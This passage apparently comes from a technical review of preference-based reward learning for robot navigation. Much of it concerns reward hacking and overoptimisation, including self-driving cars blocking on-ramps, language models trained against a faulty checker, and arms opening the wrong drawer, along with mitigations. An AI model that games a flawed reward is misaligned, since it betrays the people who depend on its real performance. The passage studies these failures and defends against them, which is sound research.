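Errors in the labels had a similar effect. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of labeller. Some chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, some gave later moments more weight, some skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and some made a mistake one time in ten. The resulting policies were much worse, but accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels for the labellers who skipped poor pairs and for the Bradley-Terry labellers, even though the latter mislabelled just under 3 per cent of the pairs. The result for skipped pairs is a concern for CHOP because its team left "both bad" answers out of training.

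Some preferences are hard to learn even from complete and correct data. A successful scratch requires contact near the itch, a small movement since the last contact and limited force. The model received all this information but did not learn to combine it, even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched. Whether a robot cuts through a conversation also depends on a combination of simpler facts: where two people stand, which way they face and where the path runs. SCAND's conversation labels could provide a similar input, but HALO doesn't use them.

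More comparisons can prevent misidentification. In a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the model ranked the policies correctly with 52,326 comparisons but not with 780. These experiments also used simulated arms and let the policies explore freely, so their failure rates don't carry over to a robot that learns from recorded drives.

### Asking for more than a choice

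One remedy is to choose the questions more carefully. Chen and colleagues developed a method called IMPEC, which builds a single ranking of recordings, from best to worst:

1. The reward model estimates how uncertain it is about its own weights.
2. The program picks the recording whose place in the ranking would reduce that uncertainty most.
3. A person compares it with recordings already in the ranking until the program finds its place. Recordings that are equally good share a place.
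4. The program works out how the new recording compares with all the others and adds those comparisons to the training data.

The last step saves a lot of work because, if each question halves the remaining range, sorting 30 recordings takes at most 119 questions and yields up to 435 comparisons.

The table shows the average return under the true reward over five runs per task. The standard method and IMPEC had the same limit on the number of questions.

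| Task | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty grid | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Water, random obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Water, lava to avoid | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Key, usually yellow | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Door, usually in the upper wall | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

IMPEC did better on average in every task, but only one difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, and correcting for six tests would weaken that result. Most of the gap comes from runs in which the reward depended on the wrong feature. In a larger test, this happened in 2 of 25 runs with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with the standard method (p = 0.08). Choosing informative questions without building a ranking also failed 6 times, so the ranking seems to matter.

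The standard method matched IMPEC's consistency only with 1,500 comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but IMPEC used 300 answers, 150 from ready-made comparisons and 150 from sorting questions, so the standard method needed five times as many.

IMPEC has two weaknesses that matter for navigation. First, a wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place in the ranking, which leads the program to derive more wrong comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in the answers low in their tests and acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to it. Second, IMPEC asks only about existing recordings. If none of them shows an agent standing still away from the goal, no question can reveal that still water is irrelevant.

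Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) had people choose between two videos of a robot and then explain the choice in a text box. The language model GPT-4 matched each explanation to three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. It also recorded whether the person liked or disliked what the robot did, and whether the feature's value was high or low.

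If someone wrote that the robot kept well away from people, the program found the part of the preferred video where the robot was farthest from them. Training then raised the reward for those moments. For a complaint, training lowered the reward for the matching moments. (The printed loss has these signs reversed, presumably by mistake.) The explanations help show which moments led to a person's choice.

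The team tested PREDILECT in a simulated room where a robot had to reach a star while three people walked around. Forty people recruited online each answered 20 questions, half with the text box and half without. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone.

This shows that explanations add useful information, but not that they corrected a misidentified reward, because Holk and colleagues did not build a known coincidence into the task. GPT-4 identified the right features 86 per cent of the time, and about 12 per cent of the features it reported were ones the person hadn't mentioned. A more basic limit is that the designers chose the three features in advance, so if someone objects that the robot cut through a conversation, the program can at best record it as a complaint about distance.

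### What the camera leaves out

Even a perfect set of questions can't help a reward model that lacks the information the answers depend on. Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, and success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The 97.3 per cent is higher than the figure in the earlier table, probably because this model was a larger network.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what the task was without information about the food.

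Missing information also explains why HALO's robot sometimes turns back towards an obstacle that has left the image. Suppose the camera's view extends 35 degrees to each side and the robot is passing a post 0.6 metres to its right. The post leaves the image when it is still 0.86 metres ahead. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot takes another 1.1 seconds to draw level with it. During that time, the image may look the same as it would without the post, in which case the model has to give a right turn the same score whether or not the post is there. If most such images come from drives with nothing there, the right turn will score well.

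Seneviratne and colleagues report that by the time the obstacle reappears, it is often too late for the robot to change course, especially where there is little room to turn. The robot also accounts poorly for its own width, which makes this worse.

Giving the model several past images would help it account for the post, but each extra image adds inputs that may correlate with good driving only by chance. Tien and colleagues point to earlier research in which cloned policies performed worse when given more information. A small map of recently seen obstacles might be safer than raw images, because it adds the post's location and little else.

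It is less clear whether HALO's reward depends on lighting. The robot sometimes failed to avoid obstacles in places where it had succeeded before, but it also managed to drive at night and among glass and glare. A reward that depended on shadows or brightness could cause these irregular failures, but so could a vision network that sometimes missed an obstacle, even if the reward was otherwise sound. The team often couldn't tell why the robot had failed. A simple check would be to darken or brighten recorded images and see whether the order of the 25 scores changes.

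HALO's saved versions drove differently from one another, which is also consistent with misidentification. Versions that fit the rankings about equally well may rely on different features. The team used the error on held-out data to decide when to stop training, and discovered the differences in driving only when the robot drove.

Operators may also react to things outside the image, such as a cyclist coming up from behind. A few such cases would act like noise, but if operators regularly swerve for cyclists outside the image on certain kinds of path, the model would learn to swerve whenever it sees that kind of path. SCAND's lidar scans might show some of what the operators saw, but HALO doesn't use them.

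Seneviratne and colleagues compared operators and policies on sets of five images and found that the operators always drove faster or turned more sharply. The researchers consider the policies' actions more appropriate given what the images show. But a policy would also produce gentler actions if it averaged over operators who did different things. HALO's policy network outputs a single bell-shaped distribution over actions, which can't have separate peaks for turning left and right.

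### When people weigh risks unevenly

When an action can turn out in several ways, researchers usually take its value to be the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability, and to mind losses more than they value equal gains. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described both tendencies in *cumulative prospect theory*.

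Suppose a robot can slow down, which is worth 0 points, or drive on. Driving on gains 1 point 98 per cent of the time and leads to a light bump, worth −10 points, the other 2 per cent. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for a typical person, the calculation changes as follows:

| | Simple average | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the gain | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Weight on the bump | 0.02 | 0.08 |
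| Value of the bump | −10 | −17.1 |
| Total for driving on | +0.78 | −0.40 |

The typical person prefers to slow down. A reward model that assumes simple averaging can fit this choice only by setting the penalty for a bump above 49 points. The robot would then accept a 40-point delay to avoid a bump that was sure to happen, even though the person rated that bump at 10 points.

Tung, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), using simulated corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. They ran each of seven robot actions 50 times per scene to find the range of outcomes, then generated comparisons from artificial users. Some users averaged outcomes, and others followed prospect theory with typical or exaggerated parameters. One learner assumed that users average outcomes, and another estimated the user's attitude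 to risk along with the reward.

When users were risk-sensitive, the learner that accounted for risk chose clearly better actions in new scenes, and the learner that ignored risk improved less with more data. The learner that ignored risk did better when users judged actions by their average outcome, because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

The same formula generated the artificial users' choices and shaped the successful learner, so this experiment shows what happens if people follow prospect theory, not whether they do when they judge robots. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. CHOP's annotators preferred stopping, which may be a sign of the effect. They may have cared more about safety than SCAND's operators did, or given more weight to unlikely accidents. Their choices between paths drawn on a still image don't show which.

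### When people disagree

Averaging across people can also make the reward wrong. If half of them would pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, a single reward fitted to HALO's distance-based rankings scores driving straight ahead highest, as at the T-junction.

If some people want the robot to pass a pedestrian at 0.5 metres per second and others at 1.5, an average of 1.0 may suit everyone fairly well. Averaging fails when the options on either side are acceptable but the one between them is not, as when the robot can turn left or right around a pedestrian but would hit them by going straight. People who rank these three paths would probably put going straight last, and a reward fitted to their rankings would score the two turns equally.

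Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, fit several rewards at once. Their model assumes that each ranking comes from one of M groups and that group m supplies a share α_m of the rankings:

$$P(a_1 \succ \dots \succ a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r_m(a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{r_m(a_k)}}$$

Each product is an ordinary Plackett-Luce probability computed with one group's reward. Nobody has to label the groups in advance, and the same person can belong to different groups at different times. Myers and colleagues describe a timid driver who becomes more aggressive when in a hurry.

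Anonymous pairwise choices may not reveal the groups. If half the people strongly prefer left and half strongly prefer right, left wins 50 per cent of comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Longer rankings can distinguish these cases. When people rank two left paths and two right paths, those with strong preferences put both paths on their favoured side first, while indifferent people mix the sides.

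A theorem that Myers and colleagues build on guarantees that rankings of K options can identify M groups, given enough data, if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \tfrac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

Rankings of six options are therefore enough for two groups, and rankings of eight for six. CHOP has only four paths per image, for which the theorem guarantees only one group. Its annotators disagreed on about a fifth of comparisons, but finding out whether their tastes consistently differed would probably require linking each annotator's answers across images. HALO's rankings have 25 options, far more than the theorem requires, but a program fills in most of the order, so they contain little information about how people differ.

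In simulations with two groups, more rankings reduced the error of the two-reward model but not that of a single reward. Myers and colleagues also asked 26 people, in pairs with possibly different tastes, to rank videos of a robot arm putting a banana on one of three shelves. Choosing informative sets of videos made the model's predictions improve faster than choosing sets at random. But the study measured how well the model predicted further rankings, not whether the robot satisfied either person.

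The designer also has to choose the number of groups. In a simulation with five groups, assuming seven worked about as well as assuming five, and the only significantly worse choice was a single reward for everyone. Guessing too high therefore seems safer than assuming that everyone agrees.

### Adjusting the reward to a person

A mixture model describes the preferences in a population, but the robot still has to decide which reward to use with the person in front of it. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) lets the user decide. Its robot always receives rewards for approaching the goal and penalties for collisions. Three further terms have adjustable weights: keeping away from the person, arriving quickly, and driving like a demonstration. The reward for driving like a demonstration comes from D-REX's automatic rankings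 of noisy runs.

The weights vary during training and the policy receives them as an input, so the user can change them later without retraining. In 3,300 simulated runs with 33 different weightings, the robot always reached the goal without a collision. At the highest weight on distance, it stayed at least 1.18 metres from the person on average, compared with 0.64 metres for a policy trained only on goals and collisions. A simpler method that also gave the weights to the policy succeeded in fewer than 55 per cent of runs.

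The policy also worked on two real robots, including one it had not trained on. However, de Heuvel and colleagues trained it around one motionless person, and the demonstration was a scripted circle around that person, not anyone's actual preference. When the robot kept further from the person, it also drove closer to other obstacles, which a user might not expect.

Few people would want to set numerical weights, and the right ones may differ between a kitchen and an office. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets users state preferences in ordinary language. A vision-language model describes the room, the objects, the lighting and whether people are present. A language model stores each preference as a readable rule that applies in a certain context. A second language model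 turns the relevant rules into weights for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed.

In one study, 24 participants rated the better model's rules 6.35 out of 7 for how easy they were to interpret, without watching a robot follow them. In separate trials with a real robot, asking for more distance from people increased the average distance from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in a home and from 0.94 to 1.23 in a supermarket, with five runs per condition.

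Not every request worked as a user would expect. Asking for efficiency in the home shortened the route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the robot's average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip takes about 33 seconds instead of 14. The measure of efficiency was path length, which may not be what users have in mind.

The system is also slow to respond to changes. Describing a scene takes almost 10 seconds on average, and choosing the weights takes another 3. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot covers 2.6 metres in that time, which is close to the length of the test routes. The navigation policy still avoids collisions during this delay, but a preference about people may take effect only after the robot has passed them. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the vision model can report people who aren't there or miss people who are. They also say the robot should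 ask users about conflicting preferences instead of letting a language model resolve them.

Personal settings suit a home or an office, where the robot meets the same people repeatedly. On a public pavement, it mostly meets strangers who have never stated a preference, but a mixture of rewards could still help. If one group prefers the robot to pass on the left and another on the right, the robot can choose one group's reward and keep to it for the whole encounter. Some pedestrians would prefer the other side, but passing on either side is better for them than driving straight at them.

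## What happens when a robot optimises a flawed reward, and what helps?

A flaw in a reward matters most when a program searches for actions that score well, because the search favours actions whose scores are too high. Suppose a planner compares 25 movements. The reward model scores 24 of them correctly but gives driving at a glass wall three points too many. The average error is only 0.12 points, and a spot check of one random movement would miss the flaw 24 times out of 25. But the planner will drive at the wall unless another movement's correct score is more than three points higher than the wall's.

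Random errors do less harm than errors concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, such as those of a reward that depends on the wrong features. If all 25 movements are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score will be about one point too high on average. The robot loses nothing by choosing that movement, because the others are no better. When the movements do differ in quality, random errors make the search less effective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the case where true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. If both have the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of real improvement on average, so optimising harder still helps.

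### Defining reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the reward used in training, called the *proxy*, with the true reward, which expresses what people want. The pair is *hackable* if the two rewards put some pair of policies in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

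J is a policy's expected return. Changing from policy π to π′ raises the score but makes the behaviour worse. The definition covers any such change, whether or not training would produce it.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is one point per clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher on it by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which leaves the owner with one fewer clean room. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order to the true reward. The rankings can still conflict if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns an average of 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

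Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. If the robot may use any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or rates them all the same. If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy nearly always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the original proof.) However, someone who fits a reward to preference rankings can't tell whether it is unhackable.

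Almost every learned reward is hackable in this sense, so the definition doesn't help much in deciding which ones to worry about. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the base policy's behaviour, which excludes rewards that were never reasonable. Hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

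One test used a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The true reward depended on everyone's commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. In normal traffic, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. But the self-driving cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. By the true reward, the result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving.

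### How quality changes as optimisation continues

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in language models. A six-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of answers in place of human judges. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against those smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but then the large model's score began to fall while the small model's kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

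In one method, the program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true score then follows the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the new behaviour has moved from the original. The constant α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β determines how quickly the errors catch up. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different shape, which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

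*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since derived a law that includes the amount of preference data and closely fits the paper's experiments. The problem also affects methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

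Optimising a flawed reward can severely reduce true performance. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training against a faulty automatic checker raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

### Which behaviours become more common

These curves describe overall quality, but a robot can improve overall while one kind of bad behaviour spreads. The reason is easiest to see when training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

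$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here τ is a whole drive, and β is now the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The best policy for this objective has an exact formula, which is the DPO relation solved for the policy:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each drive's new probability is its old probability multiplied by an amount that grows with its reward.

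Suppose a delivery robot arrives politely in 20 per cent of its drives, arrives by cutting through a group of people in 10 per cent, and stalls in the other 70 per cent. The reward model gives a polite arrival 1.0 and a stall 0.1. The table shows the effect of optimisation if it gives a rude arrival 0.8, and if it gives a rude arrival 1.1, perhaps because the route is shorter:

| β | Rude = 0.8: polite | Rude | Stalled | Rude = 1.1: polite | Rude | Stalled |
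|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 18% | 30% | 46% | 28% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 15% | 3% | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 6% | <1% | 42% | 58% | <1% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1% | <1% | 21% | 79% | <1% |

When rude arrivals score 0.8, the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly, yet mild optimisation still nearly doubles the number of rude arrivals. The average reward starts at only 0.35, so both rude and polite arrivals replace stalls. The share of rude arrivals peaks at 18 per cent, when the average reward reaches 0.8, and polite arrivals then replace them.

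With a score of 1.1, polite arrivals rise at first and then fall, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. The HALO experiments counted every arrival without a collision as a success. By that measure, the success rate here would climb from 30 per cent to almost 100.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The closest evidence from robots concerns arms that handle objects, not robots that drive. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has carried out an instruction. The simulator separately recorded which drawer had moved. As a control, the team repeated the training with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened.

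| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another video-based model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Measured opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Both rates rose in all five training runs with Robometer. The control differed only in its reward, so the reward caused the extra wrong-drawer failures.

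A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0 per cent of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, this fell to 53.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The overall figure was high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, and Robometer scored successes above those 91.4 per cent of the time.

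The formula explains the result because wrong-drawer attempts had an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32. Luo and colleagues used the formula to reweight the starting policy's attempts, setting β to match the increase in reward from training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2. An exact match was unlikely because training can create new behaviour as well as reweight the old.

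The trained arm is better than the original if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than opening none, but it is worse if the harm from opening the wrong drawer exceeds about 94 per cent of the value of a success. For a robot moving among people, cutting through a group instead of stalling could easily do more harm than that.

In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks from one position higher than stacks from the other. Before training, Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only in the arrangement that put the decoy in the favoured position. After training, wrong stacks had risen from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and fallen to zero in the other two.

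The drawer result also held on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training with the measured opening. The gap between the two trained versions is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25.

Stronger optimisation produced the other pattern in the delivery example. In a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, one training run reduced successes from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

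### Where navigation is most exposed

A planner that compares 25 movements optimises only mildly. Gao and colleagues measure optimisation by KL divergence, which is about 2.3 for the best of 25 random samples and about 10 for the best of 60,000, the most they tried. But their samples came from a competent policy, while HALO's planner considers a fixed range of speeds and turning rates, so many of its options are movements that no careful driver would make in that place. It also chooses five times a second, and a mistake can take the robot somewhere no operator drove, where the scores are even less reliable.

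Offline learning is safer to the extent that it stays with recorded actions. IQL's weights have the same exponential form as the formula above, with an action's advantage in place of the reward. In principle, they can make a recorded habit more common but can't introduce a new one. If 10 per cent of recorded drives cut through groups of people, a flawed reward could make the robot do so more often. If the recorded drivers were careful, there is little bad behaviour to amplify. TD3+BC and CHOP can move further from the recordings, so they are more exposed to flaws in the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that offline algorithms might prevent reward hacking, but they didn't test this.

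Online training is the most exposed to flaws in the reward, because the robot produces new behaviour and training reinforces whatever scores well. Each training run in the drawer experiment used 5,040 attempts. Online training with a learned reward can still help. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a driving model this way and raised its simulator score from 40.2 to 51.4, although training with the rule-based score that the reward model imitates worked better.

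New human feedback during training can correct errors as they appear, as in FAPL. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that optimises the repaired reward is no worse than the reference policy.

Few cases of reward hacking in navigation are on record, and most concern hand-written rewards. A documented case of a mobile robot hacking a reward learned from human preferences is hard to find. More often, researchers describe an exploit in order to explain how they prevented it:

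- *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (2023) gives a robot one point whenever it gets closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Rocking back and forth for 400 steps would earn 200 points, as much as arriving. The designers therefore subtract two points at every step.
- *Robot in a China Shop* (2021) limits the length of each training run to deter hacking.
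- *ETP-R1* (2025), a system that follows written route instructions, avoids a reward for short paths because the robot could gain by taking a shortcut instead of the route described.

*SimpleVLN* (2026) tested that last choice on the same kind of task. Success rates on two benchmarks were 70.1 and 71.0 per cent when only success was rewarded, and 68.9 and 67.7 per cent when shorter paths earned more reward. This fits the concern about shortcuts, but the success rates don't show whether the robots took any.

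The small number of reported cases is weak evidence that reward hacking is rare. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them previously undocumented, and observed that researchers mostly share such stories informally. A team whose robot circles its goal will probably change the reward and publish the version that works. The usual navigation measures would also miss rude behaviour by a robot that arrives safely.

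### Staying close to known behaviour

The most common safeguard is a penalty for departing from the starting policy. *VLN-R1* (2025), another system that follows route instructions, includes a KL penalty partly to avoid reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training sooner, so it helps when good results come early in training and bad ones come late.

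In the drawer task, success and wrong-drawer failures rose together. In runs from a second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Stopping early would have meant fewer of these failures but also a smaller gain in success.

It also matters what the penalty measures. The usual version compares the actions that two policies choose in the same state, but small differences can add up. A robot that always turns 0.02 radians per second further left than a human driver would points 34 degrees away from the human's course after 30 seconds. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy*, which is how often each policy reaches a state and takes a given action there. They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which penalises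 behaviour that was rare under the base policy more heavily. These are the true rewards, in thousands, for the traffic simulation and for a simulated insulin pump whose proxy gave too much weight to cost:

| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 |
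| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disaster in the traffic task, but only the occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in the insulin task. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. Estimating occupancy also requires running the robot's new policy repeatedly, either in a simulator or in supervised driving.

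### Uncertain scores and groups of models

A program can also rely less on scores about which the reward model is uncertain. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes GARDO, a method based on the observation that hacking often occurs where the reward model is uncertain. The same reasoning supports *ensembles*, in which several reward models score each action and the program uses their average or lowest score. HALO's saved versions drove differently, so in an ensemble their scores might differ where a single version makes a mistake.

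Neither method helps with an error that all the models share. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both overrated wrong-drawer failures. Their averaged scores on the starting policy's attempts would be 0.78 for those failures and 0.56 for all attempts, so the formula predicts that training on the average would increase wrong-drawer failures too. HALO's versions share a camera, a set of annotations and a labelling program. If a post has left the image, none of them can account for it, and all may treat the way as clear with high confidence.

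### Testing each kind of failure first

The formula needs only the starting policy's behaviour, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy and label each attempt as a success or a particular kind of failure.
2. Score every attempt with the reward model.
3. Compare each failure's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, expect training to make it more common.

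In the delivery example, the check would flag rude arrivals because 0.8 is above 0.35. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt. In the stacking task, a wrong stack mainly replaced a correct one, so the team compared wrong stacks only with successes. The check was correct in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. The check required between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video.

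For a mobile robot, the labels could include cutting through a group, blocking a doorway and leaving the pavement. The check can't cover a failure that nobody thought to label or that the starting policy never commits. Observing rare failures also takes many runs. If the robot cuts through a group in 1 per cent of drives, 120 drives would contain about one example.

When the check flags a failure, the reward has to change. One repair that worked was to multiply Robometer's score by the output of a small classifier, trained on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, that estimated whether an attempt had succeeded. In runs from the second starting policy, success rose by 15.5 points instead of 8.4, and wrong-drawer failures fell by 0.6 instead of rising by 3.8. A navigation team could train a similar classifier to recognise when a robot passes between people who are talking, perhaps starting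 from SCAND's labels.

The other successful repair needed no labels. After each attempt, the program put the other drawers back in their original positions in the simulator, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points in simulation, and on the physical arm they were 10.8 per cent. This works because moving the wrong drawer leaves a visible change that a program can undo. It would not work for a robot that cuts through a group, because that leaves no such change.

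### A collision check outside the reward

The original Dynamic Window planner rejects unsafe movements before it compares scores, so a mistakenly high score can't make it choose an unsafe movement towards a wall.

Building the same rule into a training reward is harder. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a driving score that drops to zero after any collision or certain other violations. Optimising it directly can make training unstable, because so many attempts earn nothing. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave zero reward to any attempt that moved another drawer. Successful attempts also nudged the other drawers slightly, so they earned nothing too.

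A check made while driving relies on a prediction of where the robot and everything around it will be, and the planner can favour movements for which that prediction is too optimistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this problem, like reward hacking, as a reversal in the order of two policies. It proves that the problem is almost unavoidable when the robot can choose among a large enough range of policies, but also derives a planning horizon short enough to limit the loss. If the check treats pedestrians as stationary, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 1.4 metres from the predicted position after one second and 7 metres away after five.

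The check also depends on its sensor, and lidar can miss glass. Seneviratne and colleagues do not report a planner that used both lidar and HALO's score. Lidar worked better in low light, and HALO's score worked better among glass walls. A planner that first discarded the movements that lidar showed to be unsafe, then ranked the rest with HALO's score, might therefore avoid more collisions than either alone. The robot could still drive between two people who are talking, because that path is free of obstacles.
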